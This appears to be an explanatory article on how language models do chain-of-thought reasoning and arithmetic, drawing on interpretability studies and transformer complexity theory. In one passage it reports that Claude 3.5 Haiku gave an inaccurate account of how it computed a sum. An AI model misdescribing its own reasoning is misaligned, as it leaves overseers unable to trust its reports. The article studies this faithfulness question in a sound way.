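# Chain-of-thought reasoning as an algorithm built from heuristic steps

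## The question, and what is needed to follow it

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The steps are ordinary text, and the same network writes both the steps and the answer. Researchers agree that models solve many mathematics and programming problems this way that they fail when they must answer at once, but they disagree about why. The steps may carry out a general procedure, or they may string together the same narrow rules of thumb that the model uses when it answers directly. Some researchers doubt that the text of the steps explains the improvement at all.

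Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to add numbers such as 29 and 57 in two ways. In the direct version, the model reads the sum and must produce 86 immediately. In the other, it first writes out the steps of school addition, recording on each line what remains to add, the digits found so far and the carry.

| Line | Still to add | Answer so far | Carry |
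|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 + 57 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 2 + 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | – | 86 | 0 |

Between lines 1 and 2 the model adds 9 and 7, writes the 6 and carries the 1. Between lines 2 and 3 it adds 2, 5 and the carried 1. Then it copies out 86.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Models that had to answer directly failed at every size, but those that wrote out their working could do the sums once they were large enough. The models that wrote out their working also improved steadily with size on sums of nine and ten digits, which were longer than any in training.

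### What happens inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens. Nye and colleagues put spaces between digits so that each digit became its own token.

The network turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends these vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For example, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that a few heads in Llama3-8B copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), has thousands of neurons and processes each position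 separately. Each neuron *n* has an activation *a*ₙ, a number that depends on how well the incoming vector fits some pattern, and a fixed output vector **v**ₙ. The MLP's output is the weighted sum Σ *a*ₙ**v**ₙ, so the more strongly a neuron activates, the more its output vector contributes to the result.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to choose the next token. One run through the layers, which produces one token, is called a *forward pass*.

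A model uses the same number of layers for an easy sum as for a hard one, so it cannot spend more computation on a harder problem if it must answer in one forward pass. Nye and colleagues thought this was a likely cause of the failures. Writing out the steps avoids this limit because the network runs again after each new token joins the input, and attention can use what the earlier passes computed. The carried 1 in the table is now in the text, so it no longer has to be kept in the activations. Nye and colleagues also expected written results to stop small errors from accumulating, since a token is either a 6 or some other digit, with nothing in between. However, extra tokens also give the network more room to compute even if their meaning is irrelevant, because attention reads the vectors computed at earlier positions, not just which tokens are there.

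### A short history

Within months of OpenAI releasing GPT-3 in 2020, players of the text game AI Dungeon were getting the model to write out arithmetic through the game's characters. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a bibliography on the essayist Gwern's website, lists several of their forum posts from that year. Nye and colleagues followed in 2021 with the *scratchpad*, their name for the working in the table. They also tried it on other tasks, including evaluating polynomials. On that task, a model with 137 billion parameters was shown four worked examples, and its accuracy was 8.8% without a scratchpad and 20.1% with one.

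The usual name, *chain of thought*, dates from the following year, when *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defined it as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. The method needed no training. The prompt included eight problems with worked solutions. In one, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the solution is spelled out: two cans make six balls, and five plus six is eleven. The model then tended to answer a new question in the same style. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models. It helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more; smaller ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Kojima and colleagues showed in the same year that an instruction to think step by step, without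 any examples, could also produce a chain.

*Reasoning models* are trained in the habit. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's long chains of thought to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero made sixteen attempts at each question and earned reward for a correct final answer in the required format. The reward did not depend on the quality of the steps, yet the model's *traces* (the chains of thought on particular problems) grew longer and began to include checking and changes of approach.

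### Heuristics, algorithms and the parts of a trace

A *heuristic* here is a narrow rule that responds to a pattern in the input and favours certain answers, but is not right in general. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 171. A *bag of heuristics* is a mechanism in which many such rules each add a little to the scores of the answers they favour, until one answer stands out.

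An *algorithm* is a finite procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, whatever its length. Column addition, for example, can add numbers of any size using a table of 200 facts (ten digits by ten digits, with and without a carry) and a rule for moving one column to the left.

The same example shows why "heuristic or algorithm?" is too coarse a question to ask about a trace. A child who adds in columns knows by heart that nine and seven make sixteen. The single step is recall and the whole is still an algorithm. So it helps to take a trace apart. Write *x* for the problem and *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ for the steps so far. The model produces

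*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ).

Here *f* is the *step function*, the computation that turns the problem and the text so far into the next written step. For the sum, it has to get from 9 + 7 to "6, carry 1". It might use a lookup, a bag of heuristics or some exact internal method.

The *step choice* is whatever decides which step comes next, including when to check, go back or stop. Column addition leaves nothing to decide, but a competition problem leaves a lot, and a model can compute every line correctly and still choose steps that don't lead to a solution. The distinction between choosing a step and computing it is an analytical one. The same forward passes do both, so whether the network also separates them is an empirical question.

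The *written state* consists of the intermediate results in the trace on which later steps depend. We can test whether a result belongs to it by changing that result and letting the model continue. For example, if we change the carry in line 2 of the table from 1 to 0 and the model then writes 76, the carry was part of the written state. If the model still writes 86, the digit came from somewhere else, perhaps directly from the original sum. A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), uses a similar idea to distinguish scratchpads, in which later steps store and reuse earlier results, from ordinary chains of thought, in which the values merely appear one after another. According to the survey, even a scratchpad doesn't ensure that each step follows correctly from the last.

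### Three answers

The dispute is over why reasoning models work, and hardly anyone in it denies that they do. Quanta Magazine interviewed people on several sides for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), after an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and the sceptics were as impressed as anyone.

One answer is that the trace carries out a procedure, and that reading the trace means reading the computation. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would, and that anyone can look at the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof. However, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of that chain; it has kept raw traces private since 2024, as have Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement of o1 describes a model that learns to correct its mistakes and break hard steps into simpler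 ones. Wei and colleagues were more guarded, calling the chain a window on how the model *might* have reached its answer. They checked by hand 50 traces in which LaMDA, a Google model, reached the right answer, and found that 48 were logically and mathematically sound. We would expect this if the steps produce the answers, but a model can also give a sound argument for an answer it reached another way.

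Another answer is that the trace chains heuristics. On this view, each step is a plausible continuation of the text before it, and the chain works as long as the problem resembles the training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using models they trained from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations, moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet and rotating the string by one position, and wrote out the intermediate string each time. On pairs of operations from the training data, the models got the whole chain right every time. When Zhao and colleagues trained them on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, they got 0.01% right. In that test, the intermediate steps were all correct, but almost all the answers were wrong. When the models were trained on one order of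 the two operations and tested on the reverse, the steps were wrong but the answers were right, because the order doesn't affect the result.

This is good evidence that correct-looking steps and correct answers can occur without each other, but it is weaker evidence about large models. A network trained on only two operations has had little chance to learn that operations can be recombined, and Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning with as little as 0.015% of the missing kind of example let the model learn it quickly.

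The remaining answer is that the trace is not where the work is done. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has pressed this hardest. In their position paper, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, point out that training usually rewards the final answer and leaves the steps free to be anything that raises the odds of reaching it. They suggest, as a speculation, that the steps act as an addition to the prompt. If *T* is the task and *A* the added text, all that training needs is

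P(model solves *T* | *T* + *A*) > P(model solves *T* | *T*),

and nothing in that inequality requires *A* to be a valid argument, or even readable. Their own evidence comes largely from small models trained on mazes. Kambhampati also told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models do something he calls "approximate retrieval", nearer to pattern matching than to reasoning, so he has a foot in the heuristics camp as well.

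If the written steps do not produce the answer, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) offers two other explanations. The reasoning could happen in the model's internal states, which the text reports only in part, or the model could benefit simply from more computation, whatever form that takes. The three hypotheses predict different things. If the text matters most, altering a relevant step should alter the answer. If computation matters most, meaningless filler of equal length should help about as much. If the internal states matter most, researchers should be able to find the answer there before the text gives it, and to change the answer by intervening on those states. Wang favours internal states as a default, but grants that the text can become important again in tasks that force a model to write intermediate results down. He also complains that asking a model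 for steps changes the text and the amount of computation at once. A gain in accuracy therefore fits all three hypotheses, which is a problem for much of the literature.

Wei and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in 2022. They had models write only dots before answering in one test and give their reasoning after the answer in another. Neither method did better than answering directly. For those models and prompts, this is evidence against the view that extra computation alone explains the benefit of chain-of-thought reasoning.

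### The argument on LessWrong

Much of this dispute appeared in brief in the comments on a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*. The post defines a heuristic as a simple, interpretable function learned from training data, such as a rule that outputs "Paris" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. It proposes that networks generalise by combining these functions in ways that did not appear in the training data. On this view, models could still search or plan, but the searching and planning would themselves be made of heuristics.

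The post states that its main weakness is that one can break anything down into heuristics if the bag is large enough, so the hypothesis is compatible with every possible finding. A reader considered this fatal, and pointed out that simple parts do not guarantee an intelligible whole, since logic gates are easy to understand but a computer built from them is not. The reader also suggested limits that would turn the intuition into a testable hypothesis, such as requiring that each heuristic depend on fewer than five others below it.

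The replies then turned to chain of thought. One commenter held that written steps already refute the literal claim, and cited an experiment on letter-shift ciphers in which models did better on small shifts than the bag-of-heuristics picture would predict. The post's author was not persuaded, because a model might have a rule for moving a letter forward one place and a limited ability to repeat it, which would give the same results. Another reply was that even very simple linear predictors can in principle carry out any algorithm if they write steps and read them back, so success with a scratchpad may be poor evidence of intelligence. One response to this was that people have proved the same of folded paper, and that an origami machine that played Go well would still be reasoning about Go.

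By the end, the commenter and the author disagreed less than it had seemed. The commenter accepted that models contain many heuristics. The author accepted that rules combining in this way might meet the commenter's definition of an algorithm, but still found the heuristic description useful because it indicates what to look for in the network. That would be parts that turn *a* into *b* and *b* into *c*, and other parts that combine those steps.

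## Adding two numbers in a single forward pass

When a model answers "226 − 68 =" with one token, it writes no intermediate steps, so there is no written state and no next step to choose. This leaves only the step function, so short arithmetic problems are a good place to study a single step inside the network before asking what happens when a model chains many steps.

The bag-of-heuristics account comes from work by Nikankin and colleagues on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, which date from 2021 to 2024 and are now old. They studied models with only general pretraining, and mostly analysed sums that the models got right.

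### 226 − 68 in Llama3-8B

Their main method was *activation patching*, which tests a component by giving it activations that belong to a different problem. The researchers run the model on "21 + 17 =" and store what every component computes. Then they run it on "226 − 68 =" and overwrite the output of one attention head or one MLP with the stored value. If 158 becomes less likely, or 38 more likely, that component contributed to the answer. Write *r* for the right answer (158), *r*′ for the answer to the other problem (38), and P and P* for the model's probabilities before and after the patch. The size of the effect is

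E = ½ [ (P*(*r*′) − P(*r*′)) / P(*r*′) + (P(*r*) − P*(*r*)) / P*(*r*) ],

averaged over many prompts.

The MLPs mattered more than the attention heads. Only the few heads that copy the problem to the equals sign had a large effect. The first MLP acted at the positions of the numbers and the operator, and the MLPs in the second half of the network acted at the equals sign. To find out where the answer appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from the activations. The probes could pick the right answer out of 1,000 candidates only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the network.

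Patching shows that a component matters, but not that a set of components is enough. For that the researchers used *ablation*, which means removing components and seeing what still works. They replaced the activation of everything outside the proposed circuit with its average over all arithmetic prompts. Let NL be the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any token. The faithfulness of a circuit *c* is then

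F(*c*) = (NL(*c*) − NL(∅)) / (NL(*M*) − NL(∅)),

where *M* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component averaged out. The circuit reached 0.96, averaged over the four basic operations. This isn't the same as getting 96% of sums right, because the right answer can come a close second and still have a high NL.

Most of the neurons in the circuit's MLPs turned out to be unnecessary. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation only. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of these neurons for every pair of numbers and saw regular patterns in many of the plots. They sorted the patterns into types:

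| Type of heuristic | The neuron responds when … |
|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in some interval |
| Modulo | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, for example when it is even |
| Digit pattern | the digits of a number or the result fit a template |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal |
| Multi-result | the result of a division is one of a small set |

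An automatic procedure assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the prompts expected for that type. It classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation (200 in each of 16 layers). Some of these neurons directly raise the scores of plausible answers. Others respond to one of the two numbers and pass a feature to later layers.

Combined, rules this loose can still single out one number. The neuron described earlier favours results between 150 and 180. In that range, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Three neurons, one for each property, would therefore be enough, although in practice many more contribute.

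Labeling neurons is fairly weak evidence, since people chose the types after looking at the plots. The ablation tests give stronger evidence. When the researchers removed all neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums to which that type applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. For each sum, they then removed only neurons whose heuristics applied to it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The labels therefore predict which neurons a given sum depends on, which arbitrary labels would not do.

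The mechanism also makes mistakes, and a shortage of applicable heuristics doesn't explain them. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the sums that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Though the sample is small and the difference modest, the result fits a mechanism in which the model answers correctly only if its heuristics happen to give the right answer enough total support.

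Nikankin and colleagues also looked for an earlier or competing method in saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training, but found none. Accuracy depended on heuristic neurons from the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic onward, and the final set of these neurons accumulated gradually.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built a substitute for the model's MLPs out of 30 million *features*, units that are active on few inputs and that people can often interpret. They traced which features influenced which others on a particular prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

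For 36 + 59, the diagram has two main paths. One approximates the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

Neither path carries a 1, and the rough estimate makes carrying unnecessary. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate within five of the true sum is closer to the right one than to any other. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, the nearest number ending in 5, while an estimate of 89 would have led to 85. If this is how the model adds, a poor estimate should produce an answer that is wrong by exactly ten.

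When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Yet the features behind the 95 were the same as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while training built its circuits for doing sums without reference to those explanations.

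The model misdescribed its own computation here, but it gave the explanation after the answer. When a model writes down a carry before it answers, later forward passes can use it. The mismatch is therefore a reason to distrust a model's account of a single step, but a much weaker reason to think that written steps don't affect the answer.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside ordinary sums. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where the model had to predict that a measurement begun at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. So the model has memorised something like the one-digit addition table, and it uses the same entry in very different contexts.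 At least for the last digit, this is closer to how a child adds in columns than the mismatch with the model's own explanation might suggest.

### Addition as rotation

A rival account starts from how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Nikankin and colleagues used nearly the same models, so the disagreement is about how to describe the computation.

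They found that the activations for a number *a* fit the form

helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where *C* is a matrix that they fitted to the data. The first entry places the numbers along a line. Each pair of cosine and sine places them on a circle that repeats after *T* numbers, and a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

On such circles, adding means rotating. On the circle with period 10, 36 lies six tenths of the way round and 59 lies nine tenths. Adding them gives fifteen tenths, or one and a half turns, which ends at the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the sum lies 95 hundredths of the way round. In principle that position alone identifies 95, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart there, and the circles with shorter periods help to separate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark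 call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on tiny networks trained to do modular addition.

They tested the idea by patching the values that the helix formula predicts for *a* into a corrupted prompt, in place of the real activations. In GPT-J, the real activations raised the score of the right answer by up to 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the helix and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. In the same model, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for answers.

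The researchers could not find the rotation itself. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, but they could not isolate it in the network. The helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they acknowledge that the Clock could be one of several methods. For integer division and for multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a same-sized generic summary of the activations. GPT-J answers only 80.5% of these two-digit sums correctly, so if it does rotate helices, it does so with considerable error.

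### Whether the accounts conflict

The heuristic account explains why removing particular neurons breaks particular sums, and it covers all four operations, but it doesn't explain why the neurons respond to these particular patterns. The helix partly explains this for addition. A neuron that reads one position on the circle with period 5 will respond to one remainder on division by 5, and a neuron that reads a stretch of a large circle will respond to a range. But the helix account doesn't fully explain how the model performs the addition itself. The diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows ordered stages, from inputs through a lookup table to properties of the sum, which a bag of heuristics lacks. However, Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

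More recent work partly reconciles these accounts. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February in later layers, even though it represents months on a circle and could have moved six places round it. When the researchers transplanted the relevant activations from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14 (or sometimes 114). On questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had still computed the right sum internally in 63% of the tests but failed to convert that sum into a month.

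Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The model uses these same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They fall into groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle of a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The same neuron can therefore look like a heuristic in a plot of its activity and like part of a rotation in the vector it writes. The helix features probably don't account for the whole computation, since the researchers had to set them at ten times their usual strength to steer the model reliably towards a different sum.

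Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, offer another way to group the heuristics. In Llama 3 and OLMo 2, they found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of the result, even though these models read and write a number like 347 as one token. They ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The most likely changed answer was 573, which differs from 578 only in the last digit. In a small exploratory analysis, they found that the type of heuristic usually matched the group. For example, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group.

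In Llama3-8B, the swaps changed the model's top answer as intended in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. When Baeumel and colleagues inserted units activations from a sum that needed a carry, the last digit usually changed but the tens digit did not increase, so some other part of the network must handle carries. Their neuron groups contained on average 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer, compared with 1.5% for Nikankin and colleagues. The selection criteria explain some of this difference, since one team looked for neurons that are sensitive to a digit and the other for neurons that affect the answer. Still, it is hard to conclude that studies with such different circuits found the same thing.

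*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that, for three-digit addition, almost all the computation after about layer 16 happens at the last token. This is evidence about where the model adds the numbers, but *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of the mechanism as an open problem.

"Heuristic" and "algorithm" probably describe partly the same machinery here, at different levels of detail. But none of these mechanisms, including the Clock, meets the strict definition of an algorithm, since these studies mostly concern numbers short enough to be a single token. This limitation doesn't necessarily come from the transformer design. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer only to add numbers with a set number of digits, and they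 verified its whole method, including the rare cases. General language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, and an approximate method may be good enough for them.

### The same sum inside a written chain

Arithmetic in a trace rarely appears as a bare prompt like "226 − 68 =". It is usually inside a sentence or a line of code, so we first need to know whether the same neurons compute the answer in both cases. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models and found a compact set of neurons shared by all three formats. Among the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B, rules about the digits of the result were the most common, followed by rules about remainders and ranges.

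The models could still solve a problem in one format and fail it in another. Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right as code and 65% as word problems. Naganna and colleagues repaired more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions by copying the shared neurons' activations from a successful run into the failed one. They conclude that most failures come from how the shared circuit is activated, not from using a different circuit. This is reasonable, but activations from a successful run already contain the right answer in some form, so the repair doesn't show what went wrong earlier in the failed run. It does show that the later layers read the same representation in every format.

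There is also some evidence that a model computes a written step as it writes it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment on problems with a sub-answer and a final answer. Before the chain of thought began, probes could read the sub-answer 51% of the time and the final answer 18% of the time. Inside the chain, they succeeded 95–100% of the time. Because the sub-answer was sometimes readable early, the model might have computed it before the chain and then copied it out. To check this, *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* replaced the model's internal state at two positions before the chain, from layer 12 onwards. In 40 pairs of problems, this never changed the written sub-answer. The check was small, and the chains repeated the equation before solving it, which gives the model all it needs to compute the result again. When a chain does this, the circuit for an isolated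 sum is a plausible guide to what happens at that step.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) compared the circuits that compute the result of an equation in a written solution with those that detect an error in it. Error detection depended on attention heads that compare the digits of the result with those of the final answer. A model with only this check could miss a mistake that it had copied consistently from one line to the next, even if it could do the sum correctly, because the check does not redo the sum.

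The addition circuits also don't explain how a model comes to add in the first place. In the *Polymer* example, some part of the model had to recognise that a volume number and a founding year belong together before the lookup could be useful, and Lindsey and colleagues leave the question of how this happens for future work. They found a small part of the answer in the expression (4 + 5) × 3. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying 9, but other features respond to the unfinished expression and help turn the 9 into an intermediate result used to reach 27. This all happens in one forward pass. Long multiplication needs many more intermediate results, which the model can write down in a trace.

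How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects how much it must compute in a single pass. Llama 3 must produce all of 578 at once, while Gemma 2, which has a separate token for each digit, can produce the 5 and leave the rest to later passes. In Gemma 2 9B, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the next digit, a smaller and shorter-lived group for the one after it, and none for the units. They suggest that the smaller group computes whether a carry will affect the digit the model is about to write. Even without a chain of thought, such a model spreads a sum over several passes, and it has to anticipate carries because it writes the leftmost digit first. The scratchpad of Nye and colleagues avoided the need to anticipate carries by starting from the units.

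All of the neuron-level studies of general language models described here used models from 2024 or earlier, none of them reasoning models. For newer systems, the evidence is mostly about behaviour. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fitted an equation for how accuracy falls as numbers get longer, assuming that a model uses the same method at every length. The equation fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro, perhaps because Pro uses different methods for different lengths. The researchers then told the models to split each number into digits, follow a fixed procedure and write out every intermediate result. They avoided the word "addition" so that the models wouldn't fall back on a method they already knew. With these instructions, all three models fitted the curve, as one would expect if the written procedure had replaced whatever Pro normally does.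 But the error curve doesn't show how a model gets from two digits to their sum. It could still be looking up each sum, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with 6 and 9.

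## What written steps make computable

Column addition is an algorithm made by chaining simple lookups. Complexity theory has general results on how much more such a chain can compute than a single step. Theorists study an idealised *transformer*, the network design behind almost all current language models. They choose its parameters freely, rather than training it, and ask which problems it could solve for inputs of every length. Their proofs show what is possible, but not how any actual model works. They do make precise how limited one forward pass is, and how much more a transformer can compute by writing intermediate steps.

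### Shuffling five objects

One example task starts with five objects in a row, ABCDE, and a list of instructions. Each instruction is either *swap* (exchange the first two objects) or *move* (take the first object to the end). The goal is to give the final row.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ABCDE |
| swap | BACDE |
| move | ACDEB |
| swap | CADEB |
| move | ADEBC |

A list of instructions for rearranging five objects in a row is easy to follow one instruction at a time. The objects can be in 120 different orders and there are two possible instructions, so a table with 240 entries gives the next order in every case. It is much harder to find the final order in a number of parallel rounds that stays fixed as the list gets longer. A model that answers without written steps has to do this because it has a fixed number of layers.

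Some lists allow a shortcut. If every instruction is *move*, we can count the instructions and take the remainder after dividing by five. With three objects, there is a shortcut even for mixed lists. If we treat the objects as the corners of a triangle, *move* turns the triangle and *swap* flips it over. A flip reverses the effect of the turns that follow, so we can count the flips before each turn, then add up the turns, subtracting those with an odd count. These two rounds of counting are enough for a list of any length.

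Shuffles of four objects also reduce to a few rounds of counting, but shuffles of five do not, because the full set of them forms a *non-solvable* group. The same property explains why equations of the fifth degree have no general formula. Non-solvability rules out this kind of shortcut, but whether another kind exists is a question about circuits.

### One forward pass as a shallow circuit

A *Boolean circuit* is a network of gates, each of which computes a 0 or a 1 from its inputs. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth measures how long a computation takes with unlimited parallelism. A *majority gate* outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

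This section uses three classes of problems. In their definitions, *n* is the input length, and "polynomial" means at most a constant times *n*ᵏ for some fixed *k*.

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, if they may use majority gates as well as AND, OR and NOT, and if a gate may read any number of inputs.
- **NC1** contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve if each gate reads at most two inputs but the depth may grow in proportion to log *n*.
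- **P** contains the problems that an ordinary computer, working step by step, can solve in polynomial time.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is also in P.

The shuffling task is in NC1 because neighbouring instructions can be merged. Any two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, so eight instructions become four, then two, then one. A thousand instructions take ten rounds of merging and a million take twenty.

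David Barrington proved in 1989 that the task is also as hard as any problem in NC1. His construction turns a circuit into a list of shuffles. To compute "*x* and *y*", it uses two shuffles, σ and τ, that give different results in different orders. It applies σ if *x* is true, then τ if *y* is true, then undoes σ if *x* is true, then undoes τ if *y* is true. These steps cancel if either input is false, but change the row if both are true. With five objects, σ and τ can be chosen so that this change is a shuffle of the same type, which the next gate can use. Each level of the circuit makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ *n* becomes a list of about *n*² shuffles. A fixed-depth circuit that solved the shuffling task would therefore solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

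A transformer that answers without writing out steps is a circuit of this shallow kind. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the proofs, most of which assume *log precision*, meaning that the network stores each number in a number of bits proportional to log *n*. Fewer bits would prevent an attention head from spreading its attention evenly over a long text, while unlimited bits would make the model unrealistically powerful.

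The MLP in each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic on these short numbers, and a circuit of fixed depth can do the same. The model processes all positions at once, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper. Attention is harder to imitate because a head may average *n* vectors, so the circuit uses majority gates to add them. A majority gate can test whether at least *k* of *n* bits are 1 if we also feed it a suitable number of constant 0s or 1s. A row of such gates, one for each *k*, gives the exact count, and counts like these let the circuit add *n* numbers in a fixed number of rounds. Each layer thus becomes a circuit of fixed depth. The number of layers is also fixed, so the whole model has fixed depth and lies in TC0.

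If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of this kind can compose arbitrarily long lists of shuffles of five objects in a single pass.

### How much each amount of writing adds

Feng and colleagues showed that written steps let a transformer solve one problem in modular arithmetic that it probably can't solve without them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then treated the number of written tokens as a resource, like a computer's running time, and asked what a transformer gains as that number grows with the length of the input.

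| Written steps on an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | Every task that a finite automaton can do, including the shuffles |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can compute |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little computational power because there are few possible traces. If the model writes log₂ *n* tokens and chooses each from two options, only *n* different traces exist. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel to see whether each token is the one the model would have written at that point, then take the answer from the one trace that passes. A larger vocabulary allows more traces, but the number remains polynomial. With *n* steps, the number of traces grows exponentially, and this method no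 longer works.

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. The shuffling task is a finite automaton whose states are the 120 possible rows and whose input symbols are *swap* and *move*. The transformer writes the current row after each instruction, as in the table above, so each pass only has to apply one instruction to the last row written. This removes the task's only difficulty, which was composing many instructions.

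Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers that write polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time. A computer can simulate polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time, so these transformers can't solve problems outside P, and they can simulate any polynomial-time computation. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running so many passes of a large model would probably be impractical.

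Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result using circuits. They considered transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, which is closer to the 16- or 32-bit arithmetic of real models. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class than TC0 because its circuits have no majority gates. It therefore can't always tell whether most of a long string of bits are 1s. With *T* written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. Roughly, each token records the value of one gate, and later passes read the values they need.

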